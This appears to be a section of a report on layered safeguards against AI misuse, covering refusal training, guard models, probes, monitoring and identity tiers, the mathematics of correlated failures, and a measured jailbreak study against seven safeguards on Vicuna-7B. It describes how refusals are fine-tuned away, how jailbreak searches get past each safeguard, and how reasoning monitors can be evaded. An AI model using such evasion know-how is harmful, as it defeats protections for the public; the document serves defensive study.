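Refusal training leaves the capability in place and changes what the model does when someone asks for it. Developers usually start by writing example requests with good responses, including refusals, and training the model to imitate those responses. Next, people choose the better of two answers, and the developers train the model to give the kind of answer people prefer. Some companies have an AI system do part of the judging, following written principles. Finally, testers look for jailbreaks, and the developers train the model to refuse those as well.

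A model's refusals are stored in its weights, so any copy of the weights includes them. But anyone who holds the weights can remove this barrier. The Frontier Model Forum warns that targeted fine-tuning can undo refusals, because refusal training changes the model's behaviour more than its underlying abilities.

### Barriers around the model

On the hosted service, a request has to pass several more barriers before it leads to an answer, and some continue to act afterwards.

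*Identity checks and tiered access* determine who can use a model and for what. A company can block users in countries under sanctions, ask for an identity document, or give verified researchers answers that it withholds from everyone else. For its Life Science Research Special Access Program, for example, OpenAI is building a less restricted service for institutions it selects after reviewing their biosafety and security. In its July 2025 taxonomy, the Frontier Model Forum still classed identity verification as experimental or proposed. It warned that people could use stolen identities, and that the checks could shut out users with good reasons to stay anonymous.

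*Guard models* are separate AI models that read the request, the answer or both. Checking the answer matters because a harmless-looking request can still produce something dangerous. Anthropic built a guard model for biology by writing rules about which requests to allow, producing training examples that followed those rules, training a small model on the examples, and checking that it still caught harmful requests. When this guard model flags a request to Fable 5, the system sends the request to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. This fallback is a partial barrier because the user still gets an answer, but a less useful one.

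A guard model typically scores each request for how likely it is to be harmful, and the developer chooses the score at which the system intervenes. Suppose that ten requests in a million are harmful. A guard model that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will stop about 10,000 harmless requests. A stricter setting might catch the tenth harmful request, but it would also stop more harmless ones.

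Anthropic accepted many false alarms at first. It launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked, and in August it introduced a retrained guard model that reduced biology fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Biology requests are harder to filter than water because nobody wants the pathogens in water, while the same biological knowledge can heal or harm. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by studying parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

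*Probes* examine the model's internal state. While a model processes a request, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent what it has read so far. To build a probe, researchers run the model on many requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless, record the activations, and fit a simple formula that separates the two groups:

estimated chance of harm = σ(w · h + b)

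Here h is the list of activations, and w is a list of the same length that gives the importance of each one. The formula multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results and adds a constant, b. The function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. If the number for a new request is too high, the system can block the answer or send the request to a larger guard model to be checked. Probes need little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway.

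Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read that too. Bengio and colleagues warn that if developers use the monitor's findings to train the model, the suspicious reasoning may disappear from the text while the harmful answers continue.

*Monitoring and account bans* work over a longer period. A series of requests can suggest that someone is gathering information for a weapon even if each request looks innocent. Staff or automated systems look for such patterns, and the company can then close the account. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies frequently disable accounts they find engaging in crime. Monitoring needs records, so by default Anthropic keeps prompts to its Fable models and the models' responses for 30 days, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*. For business customers who object, it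 is introducing a system that stores the records in the customer's own cloud account and runs automated checks there. By default, the customer will do any human review.

Monitoring often takes effect after the user has some answers, so it helps most against plans that need many requests. It may come too late if one answer is enough.

### Barriers outside the developer

CSET notes that biological designs made with AI are only predictions until someone produces them in the real world. To turn a model's answer into a weapon, a person also needs materials, equipment and somewhere to work, and other organisations control many of these.

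Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who is buying. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in 2025 that no law required these companies to screen orders and that some did not. Sellers of specialised equipment can check their customers, and laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens can vet their staff. Governments can restrict exports and license automated laboratories that do experiments for remote clients. Other organisations run these barriers, but AI developers can warn them about the misuse they see.

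These are secondary barriers because they act after the model has given help. Unlike most secondary barriers in the F-diagram, they act where the routes have rejoined, so they can stop a person whether the help came from a hosted model, a stolen one or a textbook. They work only if the harm requires something that others control. Someone planning a cyberattack may already have the computer they need, which leaves mostly the target's own defences.

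### Which barriers stand on which route

| Route | Filtered training data | Refusal training | Guard models, probes and monitoring | Identity checks and bans | Outside controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning access | Yes, but customers can add knowledge | Weakened | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stolen weights | Yes, but the thief can add knowledge | Removable | No | No | Yes |
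| Open-weight models | If the developer filtered, but users can add knowledge | Removable | No | No | Yes |
| Rival providers | The rival decides | The rival decides | The rival decides | The rival decides | Yes |

"Yes" means that a developer can put the barrier there, not that every developer does or that the barrier works well.

When customers can fine-tune a model, the developer loses part of one barrier but keeps control of the servers, so it can still inspect the customers' training examples and run guard models on the fine-tuned model. Both precautions matter even with honest customers, because fine-tuning can have side effects. Bengio and colleagues describe models that gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure code.

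The only barrier specific to stolen weights is the security that prevents the theft. If that security fails, only the barriers inside the model remain, and the thief has unlimited time to remove them. This route may get less attention than it deserves. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite compared how well AI companies had kept their voluntary commitments and found that they did worst on protecting their weights.

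Developers of open-weight models can filter the training data and train the model to refuse, but after publication they cannot monitor its use, ban users or recall the model. Bengio and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned numerous open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards. They consider data filtering more promising for these models than the alternatives, but describe the available techniques overall as immature.

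Developers concentrate most of their safeguards on routes where they run the model themselves. The Frontier Model Forum lists fifteen safeguards that developers could use. Nine of them, including guard models, account monitoring and identity checks, work only while the developer or another cooperative host controls access to the model. Of the other six, two are forms of refusal training. In 2025, only refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs appeared in the safety frameworks of all the Forum's member companies. Both are strongest on the hosted service.

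In sanitation, a latrine is a primary barrier that protects every route. Guard models and identity checks are also primary barriers, because they keep the dangerous capability from getting out of the developer's system, but they can't stop it from getting out as a file of weights. Filtered training data comes closest to a latrine, because its effect stays with every copy of the model, at least until someone trains the missing knowledge back in. However, it covers only one developer's model.

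### One model behind two sets of barriers

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released a single model as two products (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards in those fields, but is available only to applicants Anthropic has vetted.

For most applications, when Fable's guard models flag a cybersecurity request, the system sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. Anthropic had introduced this arrangement five months earlier in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers all users, most of whom have no reason to ask about either field, so it is a poor guide to how often the safeguards intervene for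 a biologist.

Security workers can apply for Mythos through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software | Identity or business verification, basic account security |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences | Also evidence of professional work, background checks and stricter account security |
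| Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Also an in-depth review with the US government |

Some barriers apply at every tier, including bans on extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks and several other uses. Participants generally have to let Anthropic keep records of their use, and Anthropic can withdraw access if it sees them break the rules. A parallel programme lets life scientists use Mythos for professional research.

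Moving from Fable to Mythos thus weakens one barrier and strengthens another. Anthropic's guard models stop less, so protection depends more on whether Anthropic has judged the applicant correctly and whether the applicant keeps the account safe. A stolen account would give a criminal the same access as the security team that owns it, which is presumably why Anthropic has strict rules about passwords and keys.

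The exchange makes sense because a guard model cannot easily tell a criminal from a professional who needs the same technical help. An identity check uses information that is not in the request. It does not detect a real professional with bad intentions, so monitoring remains useful in every tier.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a small indication of how much Fable's safeguards hinder legitimate users. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable scored 74.6% because the safeguards intervened on some tasks. They must hinder people much more when their whole job falls in a restricted field. The comparison does not measure how much misuse the safeguards prevent.

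Fable and Mythos run on the same weights but have different barriers around the model. Someone who stole the weights would bypass both Fable's guard models and Mythos's identity checks.

### Slices of cheese

AI developers and their advisers usually explain layered safeguards with an analogy from James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents in fields such as aviation and medicine. Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up and let a hazard through.

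The version that Bengio and colleagues published in 2025 has four slices, in this order: training, safeguards on the finished product, monitoring after release, and society's ability to resist or recover from harm. They describe all current techniques as flawed but expect a combination to give much stronger protection. The general strategy is called defence in depth, which Bengio and colleagues define in the full 2026 report as using multiple independent and overlapping layers, so that if one fails, others still work.

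Calling the safeguards "independent", as that definition does, is a strong claim. The Frontier Model Forum likewise wants safeguards that "fail independently of each other" and gives this as a reason for combining technical and societal measures, but it does not measure whether the failures are independent. Bengio and colleagues also cite research in which attacks designed to break each layer got past several at once. Independence is therefore better understood as a goal than as a known property of the safeguards.

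Slices in a stack represent barriers in series. This fits the hosted service well, since the same request may face an identity check, a guard model, the model's own refusal, a probe and a second guard model. The five routes together fit it poorly, because someone who runs an altered open-weight model at home never encounters the product safeguards or the monitoring, however effective they are.

Bengio and colleagues (2026) illustrate defence in depth with an example that fits the F-diagram better than the Swiss cheese model. They point out that vaccines, masks and hand-washing can together greatly reduce infections even though none is fully effective. Hand-washing acts on germs that travel by hand, a mask acts mainly on those in the air, and a vaccine protects the person whichever way the germs arrive, so the three measures are not simply successive slices across one route. Much of the benefit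 of adding a mask to hand-washing comes from closing a second route.

A developer who thinks in terms of the Swiss cheese model is likely to add another safeguard or strengthen the existing ones, while one who uses the F-diagram will look for the route with the fewest barriers. The family in the earlier example would have gained far more from washing its hands than from boiling water it had already filtered. Similarly, adding another guard model to a well-guarded service may help less than protecting the weights better. That depends on how much misuse would take each route, which neither diagram shows.

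Unlike the F-diagram, the Swiss cheese model shows that barriers have gaps in particular places. A second guard model will often catch a request that gets past the first if their gaps are in different places, but if both were trained on similar examples, their gaps may coincide and the second will add little.

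## When can the failure rates of barriers be multiplied?

Multiplying the miss rates of several barriers gives the chance that they all miss the same harmful thing, but only if they fail independently. If the miss rates are p1, p2 and so on, the product rule is:

P(all miss) = p1 × p2 × … × pn

Multiplying failure rates can produce extremely small numbers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares a single technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures are perfectly correlated, they all fail together 10% of the time, and the single technique is the better choice.

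Dung and Mai studied alignment techniques, which developers use to keep an AI system from causing harm of its own accord. Safeguards against misuse have a different purpose, but the failure rates of both combine in the same way. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques with seven conditions that might make them fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the conditions would make several techniques fail at once.

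Nobody could confirm a failure rate like one in ten billion by testing. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, calculate that a tester must see about 4,600 uses without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails at most once in a thousand uses. The number of uses needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so one in ten billion would take about 46 billion. Multiplying failure rates is therefore most tempting when it is hardest to check that the barriers fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that has to be this reliable.

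### Between independence and perfect correlation

For two barriers there is an exact formula that works whether or not they are independent:

P(both miss) = p1p2 + φ√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

Here φ is the correlation between the barriers' failures. It is 0 if they fail independently, 1 if they always fail together, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. For two barriers that each miss 10%, the square root is 0.09.

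| φ | Both miss |
|---|---|
| −0.11 | 0% |
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% |
| 1 | 10% |

At φ = 0.4, the pair lets through 4.6 times as much as the product rule predicts. The second barrier is still worth having, since it cuts the misses from 10% to 4.6%. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply the formula to safeguards on language models, which did not fail independently in their tests. They point out that a second barrier helps whenever it blocks anything the first lets through.

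The better the barriers are, the more a small correlation matters. If the correlation φ is 0.01 and each barrier misses 10% of cases, both miss 1.09%, hardly more than the product rule's 1%. If each misses one case in a thousand, the product rule predicts that both miss one in a million, but with the same φ the figure is about eleven in a million.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also describe two limits of the formula. First, it assumes that both barriers evaluate the same input, but in a working system one safeguard may alter a request before the next one receives it. Second, φ can reach 1 only if both barriers have the same miss rate. If one barrier misses 10% of requests and the other misses 1%, φ is only 0.30 even in the worst case, where the weaker barrier misses everything the better one misses, so a low φ does not rule out complete overlap.

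### Hard requests

Two barriers can have correlated failures even if they share no parts. Suppose separate teams build two guard models and run them on separate computers. Most harmful requests are easy to recognise, but a tenth are hard for both models. Whether one model misses a given request has no effect on whether the other does. Across all requests, though, their failures are correlated because both models are more likely to miss the hard ones.

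| Harmful requests | Share of all | Each model misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Hard | 10% | 82% | 67% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 6.8% |

The product rule is correct within each row. In the easy row, 2% of 2% is 0.04%. But the rule fails for the requests as a whole, where it gives 1% but the true figure is 6.8%, which corresponds to a φ of 0.64. It fails because a request that gets past one model is probably a hard one. Hard requests are 10% of what reaches the first model but 82% of what it lets through, so the second model mostly receives requests that it handles badly.

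Adding more barriers of the same kind lowers the combined failure rate slowly. With ten, about 1.4% of harmful requests would get past all of them, compared with one in ten billion if the barriers failed independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the general form of this effect. They were studying N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer wins. Engineers hoped that separate teams would make separate mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee defined the difficulty of an input as the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on it. For two programs chosen at random:

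P(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The variance measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another. In the example with the guard models, the 10% average contributes 1% and the variance contributes the remaining 5.8%. Independence requires zero variance, which is possible only if every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications.

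They compared it to tossing two coins, each of which lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time, not the 25% that multiplying their rates would give. The difference arises because the coins share the condition, even though neither influences the other.

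The effect is much larger for reliable programs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and the hardest inputs cause a tenth of programs to fail. The average program fails twice in ten thousand runs. An engineer who assumed independence would calculate that five programs were enough for a majority vote to fail less than once in a billion runs, but it would actually take seventeen.

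### Twenty-seven programs

A year later, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, reported a direct test. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work. Before accepting each program, they ran it on its own set of 200 test cases, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested 28th program.

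The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

In some pairs, one program failed on nearly every input that made the other fail. One California program failed on 97 inputs, and two Virginia programs each failed on 94 of those. If failures were independent, the California program and the first Virginia program would be expected to share 0.2 failures. The correlation φ is lower for the first pair (0.20) than for the second (0.53) because the first Virginia program also failed on about 2,200 other inputs, compared with about 230 for the second.

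Knight and Leveson traced some of the shared failures to particular mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either mistake. The programmers had misunderstood the same mathematics, even though they worked separately and many had never met. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs.

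Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their experiment was limited to student programmers, programs of at most about a thousand lines, and a single problem. They concluded that independence did not hold for this problem, but did not claim that writing several versions was useless.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students objected strongly that the students in the experiment had programmed casually and that the testing had been inadequate. They said a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own experiment with six programs, in which testers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one was identical to a fault in another program.

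Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA team had counted identical faults without testing whether programs failed on the same inputs. Different faults, even in unrelated parts of two programs, can make both fail on the same input. They also noted that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. Their best evidence was a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which also found that the programs did not fail independently. One of the critics had worked on that study. The critics had not shown that better methods reduce shared failures, though they may still be right.

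Using several programs did help substantially. According to the reply, the average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, while groups of three that took a majority vote failed on 0.004%. Groups of three independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have failed on only about one in a million inputs, less than one-thirtieth as often. Littlewood and colleagues add that these are averages, and that some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs.

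The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs so cheap to produce that people are again experimenting with writing many versions of a program from one specification. If the same language model writes every version, it would be rash to expect the versions to share fewer mistakes than the students' programs did.

### Barriers that differ on purpose

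Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that every team works in the same way, so that the same inputs are hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If teams use different methods, an input that is hard for one may be easy for another. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = (average difficulty for A) × (average difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

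Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. When it is, the chance that both barriers fail is lower than the product of their failure rates. A team could, for instance, build guard model B to be strong exactly where guard model A from the earlier example is weak.

| Harmful requests | Share of all | A misses | B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for A | 90% | 2% | 11% | 0.22% |
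| Hard for A | 10% | 82% | 1% | 0.82% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 10% | 0.28% |

Each model still misses 10% overall, but together they miss 0.28%, less than a third of the 1% that the product rule gives. Even if B missed twice as many requests of both kinds, A and B together would miss only 0.56%, compared with 6.8% for A and a second model like A.

Such a result is possible in theory but hard to count on. Littlewood and colleagues reported one data set with a negative correlation, from an experiment in which researchers had planted errors in programs, and described it as rather contrived. They saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real system. They still expected different methods to reduce correlation, because two teams with different methods will rarely find exactly the same inputs hard. They also warned that a second barrier very different from the first can still be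 a poor choice if it is much less reliable overall.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied these ideas to computer security. They argued that probability applies to deliberate attacks, which some security specialists had disputed, because a defender doesn't know which attack will come next, even if the attackers know what they are doing. Their main example is a pair of intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for signs of a break-in. The chance that both miss an attack follows the same formula as for Littlewood and Miller's programs, so the two best detectors are not necessarily the best pair.

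They distinguish three ways to make defences differ. *Separation* keeps them apart, for instance by using different machines or teams. *Forced diversity* makes the teams use different methods, though nobody knows in advance where each will be weak. *Tailored diversity* uses knowledge of those weaknesses to make each defence strongest against whatever is most likely to get past the others, as with guard model B.

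Physical separation protects against some threats but not others. At the time, the internet relied on 13 root servers, which help computers find one another, and any one of them could keep the service going. Littlewood and Strigini considered accidental fires and floods at different sites close to independent, so the chance of losing all 13 that way was negligible. But if every server ran software with the same hidden flaw, an attacker who found it could get into all of them with little extra effort, however far apart they were.

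Their formula also shows when failure rates can be multiplied. A developer can sort harmful requests into types and measure each barrier's miss rate on each type. If at least one of two barriers has nearly the same miss rate on every request within a type, the developer can multiply the two rates for that type, then add up the products across types, weighting each by how common the type is. The tables for the guard models work this way.

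If the developer can't establish even that much, the combined miss rate still has an upper limit, because two barriers together can't miss more of any type of request than the better one misses alone. Guard models A and B together miss at most 2% of the requests that A finds easy and 1% of those it finds hard, or 1.9% overall. This limit holds however strongly the failures are correlated within each type, and it is much lower than the 10% that either model misses alone. The overall limit depends on the mix of requests, which can shift if people learn which types get through.

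An even simpler method is for a developer to send the same requests to both barriers and count how many get past both, without assuming independence. This is practical when the combined failure rate is 1% or 5%, but not when it is one in ten billion.

### Common causes and the beta factor

Engineers who work with pumps, valves and power supplies usually look for a specific event behind a joint failure. PTC's *Common Cause Failures*, a software manual, defines a common cause as an event or mechanism that can produce two or more failures at once. Its examples include extreme temperature, pressure, impact and vibration. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration disabled all three copies of a system designed to survive the loss of any one.

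A simple way to allow for such events is the beta factor, written β, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause and so take out its partner as well. If two similar components each fail with probability p, then approximately:

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers common causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If each component fails once in a thousand uses and β is 10%, both fail about once in ten thousand uses, whereas the product rule gives once in a million. Nearly all the joint failures come from common causes. If β stays the same, making each component ten times more reliable therefore makes the pair only about ten times more reliable, not a hundred times as the product rule predicts.

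Engineers can estimate β from records of how similar equipment has failed. This works less well for a new kind of safeguard, which has few such records.

The beta factor and the difficulty model describe the same problem in different ways. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) showed that the difficulty model also applies outside software, because a component's chance of failing varies with its operating conditions. If two pumps are both more likely to fail on hot days, just as guard models are more likely to fail on hard requests, the pumps' failures will be correlated even if the heat never breaks both at the same moment.

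Multiplying failure rates is generally more justified for hardware than for software, because much hardware fails by wearing out, and two parts seldom wear out together. Wyman and Johnson, in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, call common-mode failures a "fact-of-life" in the safety systems of nuclear reactors, but note that those in hardware are often spread out over time. Staff may therefore notice one failure before the next. Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, so identical copies all fail when given the same input under the same conditions.

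### Latrines, soap and software

A latrine holds faeces in a pit and soap removes dirt from skin, so they fail for different reasons. A latrine fails when the pit fills up, the slab cracks or a small child goes elsewhere, and soap fails when it runs out or someone forgets to use it. Engineers call this use of different mechanisms functional diversity, and they apply it when they give an aircraft several instruments that measure its speed by different physical principles.

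Differences in difficulty between cases also matter less in sanitation than in software. When a child defecates in the yard, the bacteria that bypass the latrine are no harder to wash off than any others. But a request that gets past one guard model is likely to be hard for other guard models to catch too. Programs written separately still have to handle the same inputs, and their programmers may have learned from the same textbooks. Separately built guard models may also have been trained on similar examples.

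Some sanitation barriers have the same weak spots. Protozoa that survive one dose of chlorine, for example, would tend to survive a second. Adding a filter fine enough to stop protozoa would work better than a second dose, and would count as tailored diversity in Littlewood and Strigini's terms.

Sanitation barriers can also fail from a common cause. A flood can fill a latrine pit, carry its contents into the well and leave so much mud in the water that chlorine works poorly. Poverty can leave a family without soap, fuel to boil water or money to empty the pit. Daily habits can also lapse together, as the use of chlorine and soap did in the Kenyan trial.

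The table for the two similar guard models also fits such habits. Suppose 90% of households skip chlorine and hand-washing on 2% of days each, while the other 10% skip each on 82% of days. Across the village, each barrier fails 10% of the time and both fail together 6.8% of the time, even if each household's lapses are independent from day to day.

Health workers can target the households where barriers fail together, because nearly all the joint failures occur in a tenth of households and a visitor can identify these by checking for soap and testing the water for chlorine. When a request gets past all of a developer's safeguards, the developer may have no record that anything went wrong. A gap in a guard model is also present wherever that model runs, whereas a cracked slab mainly endangers one family and its neighbours.

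## Do safeguards on language models miss the same attacks?

Stacking safeguards is standard advice, but Alotaibi and Ahmed found no measurements of whether any two safeguards on language models fail together. They measured this themselves on a stack of seven safeguards.

### Seven safeguards, one at a time

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023. They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. For each request, they ran an automated search for a jailbreak, first with no safeguard and then against each safeguard separately, using a search adapted to how that safeguard worked. They ran the whole procedure three times with fresh random choices, for a total of 300 attempts per safeguard. A separate AI model judged whether the answers were harmful.

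One safeguard was a guard model that checks both the request and the answer. Two were probes, which read the target model's activations at an early and a middle stage of processing. A likelihood filter blocks text to which the target model assigns a low probability, and an anomaly filter checks for odd text without using a model. A refusal prompt is a standing instruction that encourages the target model to refuse. The last safeguard, voting, runs several slightly altered copies of a request and refuses if most of them lead to a refusal.

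| Safeguard | Successful attacks, first search | Successful attacks, second search | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Refusal prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Anomaly filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Voting | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

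Against the first search, the guard model made a large difference, voting made a small one, and the other five safeguards made none that the experiment could detect. The searches against safeguards used more effort than the search against the bare model, so the 75% figures do not mean that a safeguard helped the attacker.

The second search worked differently and made far fewer tries, typically 24 per request compared with 720. It did worse against everything except the guard model, which now let through 19%. Fewer tries can't explain why it did better against the guard model. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of these attempts still failed against the guard model, but 78% failed with no safeguard, so the guard model seems to have added little. The most effective safeguard against the second search was the refusal prompt, which had done nothing against the first. A developer who had tested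 with only the first search would have kept the guard model and dropped the refusal prompt.

Other safeguards were just as uneven. The likelihood filter stopped every attempt from an older attack but none from the first search. The middle probe flagged 89% of the harmful requests in their plain form, but none of the jailbreaks that the first search produced from them.

### Same request, different input

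Whether two safeguards fail together depends on whether they are compared by request (what the attacker wants) or by input (the exact text the attacker sends). For example, the search might get one request past the likelihood filter with one input and past the guard model with another. Both safeguards are vulnerable on that request, but each might catch the input that got past the other, in which case neither input would get past both.

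Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore asked separately whether the same requests are vulnerable when an attacker can target each safeguard in turn, whether two safeguards miss the same input, and what gets through when the attacker faces all the safeguards at once. They show that answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

### Some requests are easier than others

The correlation φ between safeguards on vulnerable requests ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 across the fifteen pairs that exclude the guard model. Taken alone, that looks like strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses.

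As a control, Alotaibi and Ahmed also compared separate runs of the search against the model with no safeguard. These runs succeeded on many of the same requests, with an average φ of 0.620. No pair of safeguards had a φ more than 0.026 above that average. The three control comparisons ranged from 0.56 to 0.66, and the margin of error on a typical pair was wider than that range, so an excess of 0.026 is too small to distinguish from noise.

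The safeguards' failures were clearly not independent, but most of the correlation came from the requests. Vicuna gives some harmful answers readily and others hardly ever, whatever safeguards are used. The experiment gives no reason to blame similarities between the safeguards. When Alotaibi and Ahmed allowed for how often each request had succeeded with no safeguard, the average φ fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. A second method, which fitted a statistical model to all the attempts, put the share due to the requests' difficulty at 83%.

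Eckhardt and Lee described this effect for programs. Here, however, the difficulty lies in the target model, whose own refusals act as an eighth barrier in every test.

The correlation that remains after allowing for difficulty is small, and it may not come from the safeguards detecting harm in similar ways. The highest remaining correlation, 0.268, was between the two probes, which read the same model and were trained on the same examples. But the early probe distinguished two collections of harmless text better than it distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, so it was partly detecting topics.

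Pairs that included the guard model had correlations close to zero, between 0.01 and 0.11. This is not evidence of independence either, because the guard model missed only about three requests in each run of a hundred, which leaves almost no misses to correlate. The method is least informative about the safeguards that work best, which Alotaibi and Ahmed regard as an unsolved problem.

### Inputs that both safeguards miss

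To compare the safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran each one on the same 800 inputs, which came from one full round of searches. The likelihood filter and the early probe agreed perfectly (φ = 1.000).

The two safeguards with a φ of 1.000 agreed because neither blocked anything. The anomaly filter blocked 7 of the 800 inputs and the middle probe blocked 30, so for nearly every input these four safeguards passed on the answer the bare model would have given. The guard model blocked 786. Without a control that had no safeguard, the perfect agreement would have looked like a large shared weakness.

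Only one of the seven safeguards blocked a substantial share of these inputs, so the test could not show whether two effective safeguards miss the same ones.

### How not to predict a stack

The six safeguards other than the guard model offer a lesson in how easily the product rule goes wrong. Multiplying their success rates against the first search gives:

0.75 × 0.75 × 0.74 × 0.73 × 0.72 × 0.65 ≈ 14%

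When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the six safeguards together, 57% of attacks succeeded. This result doesn't by itself show that the safeguards' failures are so strongly correlated that they let through four times as many attacks as they would if they failed independently.

Most of the gap comes from an arithmetic mistake. Each of the six rates already includes the target model's own refusals, which stopped 26% of attacks with no safeguard in place. Multiplying the rates counts those refusals six times. If all six safeguards did nothing, attacks would succeed 74% of the time against each one, and multiplying the rates would give a combined success rate of 16% instead of the correct 74%.

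The calculation should count the target model once, and then multiply by the share of otherwise successful attacks that each safeguard lets through. The refusal prompt and the early probe let through all of them, as did the anomaly filter. For the other three:

0.74 × (0.73 ÷ 0.74) × (0.72 ÷ 0.74) × (0.65 ÷ 0.74) ≈ 62%

This estimate is rough because each rate comes from a separate search, but it is close to the measured 57%, which has a margin of error of five or six points. Once the shared barrier is counted properly, the stack did no worse than independent safeguards of the same strength would have. It let most attacks through because the individual safeguards were weak.

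### The assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed made their own prediction without assuming independence, by counting the requests on which the search had got past every member of a stack individually.

| Stack | Predicted from members | Measured | Best member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and anomaly filter | 65% | 72% | 72% |
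| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Anomaly filter and voting | 59% | 66% | 65% |

Six safeguards together did about seven points better than the best of them alone, but none of the four pairs did better than the stronger safeguard in the pair. With all seven safeguards, so few attacks succeeded that the differences could easily be due to chance.

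Every combination except the full stack let through more attacks than its members' results had predicted. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to interactions between safeguards that don't show up when each is tested alone. That may be part of it, but luck in the search could produce the same pattern. If a search happens to fail against one member, the prediction treats the request as blocked, although another try might have succeeded. By the φ formula, two runs against the bare model, each with a 74% success rate and a correlation of 0.620, would both succeed on only 67% of requests. The same method would therefore predict that two safeguards that did nothing would stop seven percentage points of attacks. The real pairs let through seven to nine points more than predicted.

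Either way, predicting from separate tests of each safeguard made the stack look safer than it was, so a developer has to attack the whole stack to find out what it lets through.

### The price in false refusals

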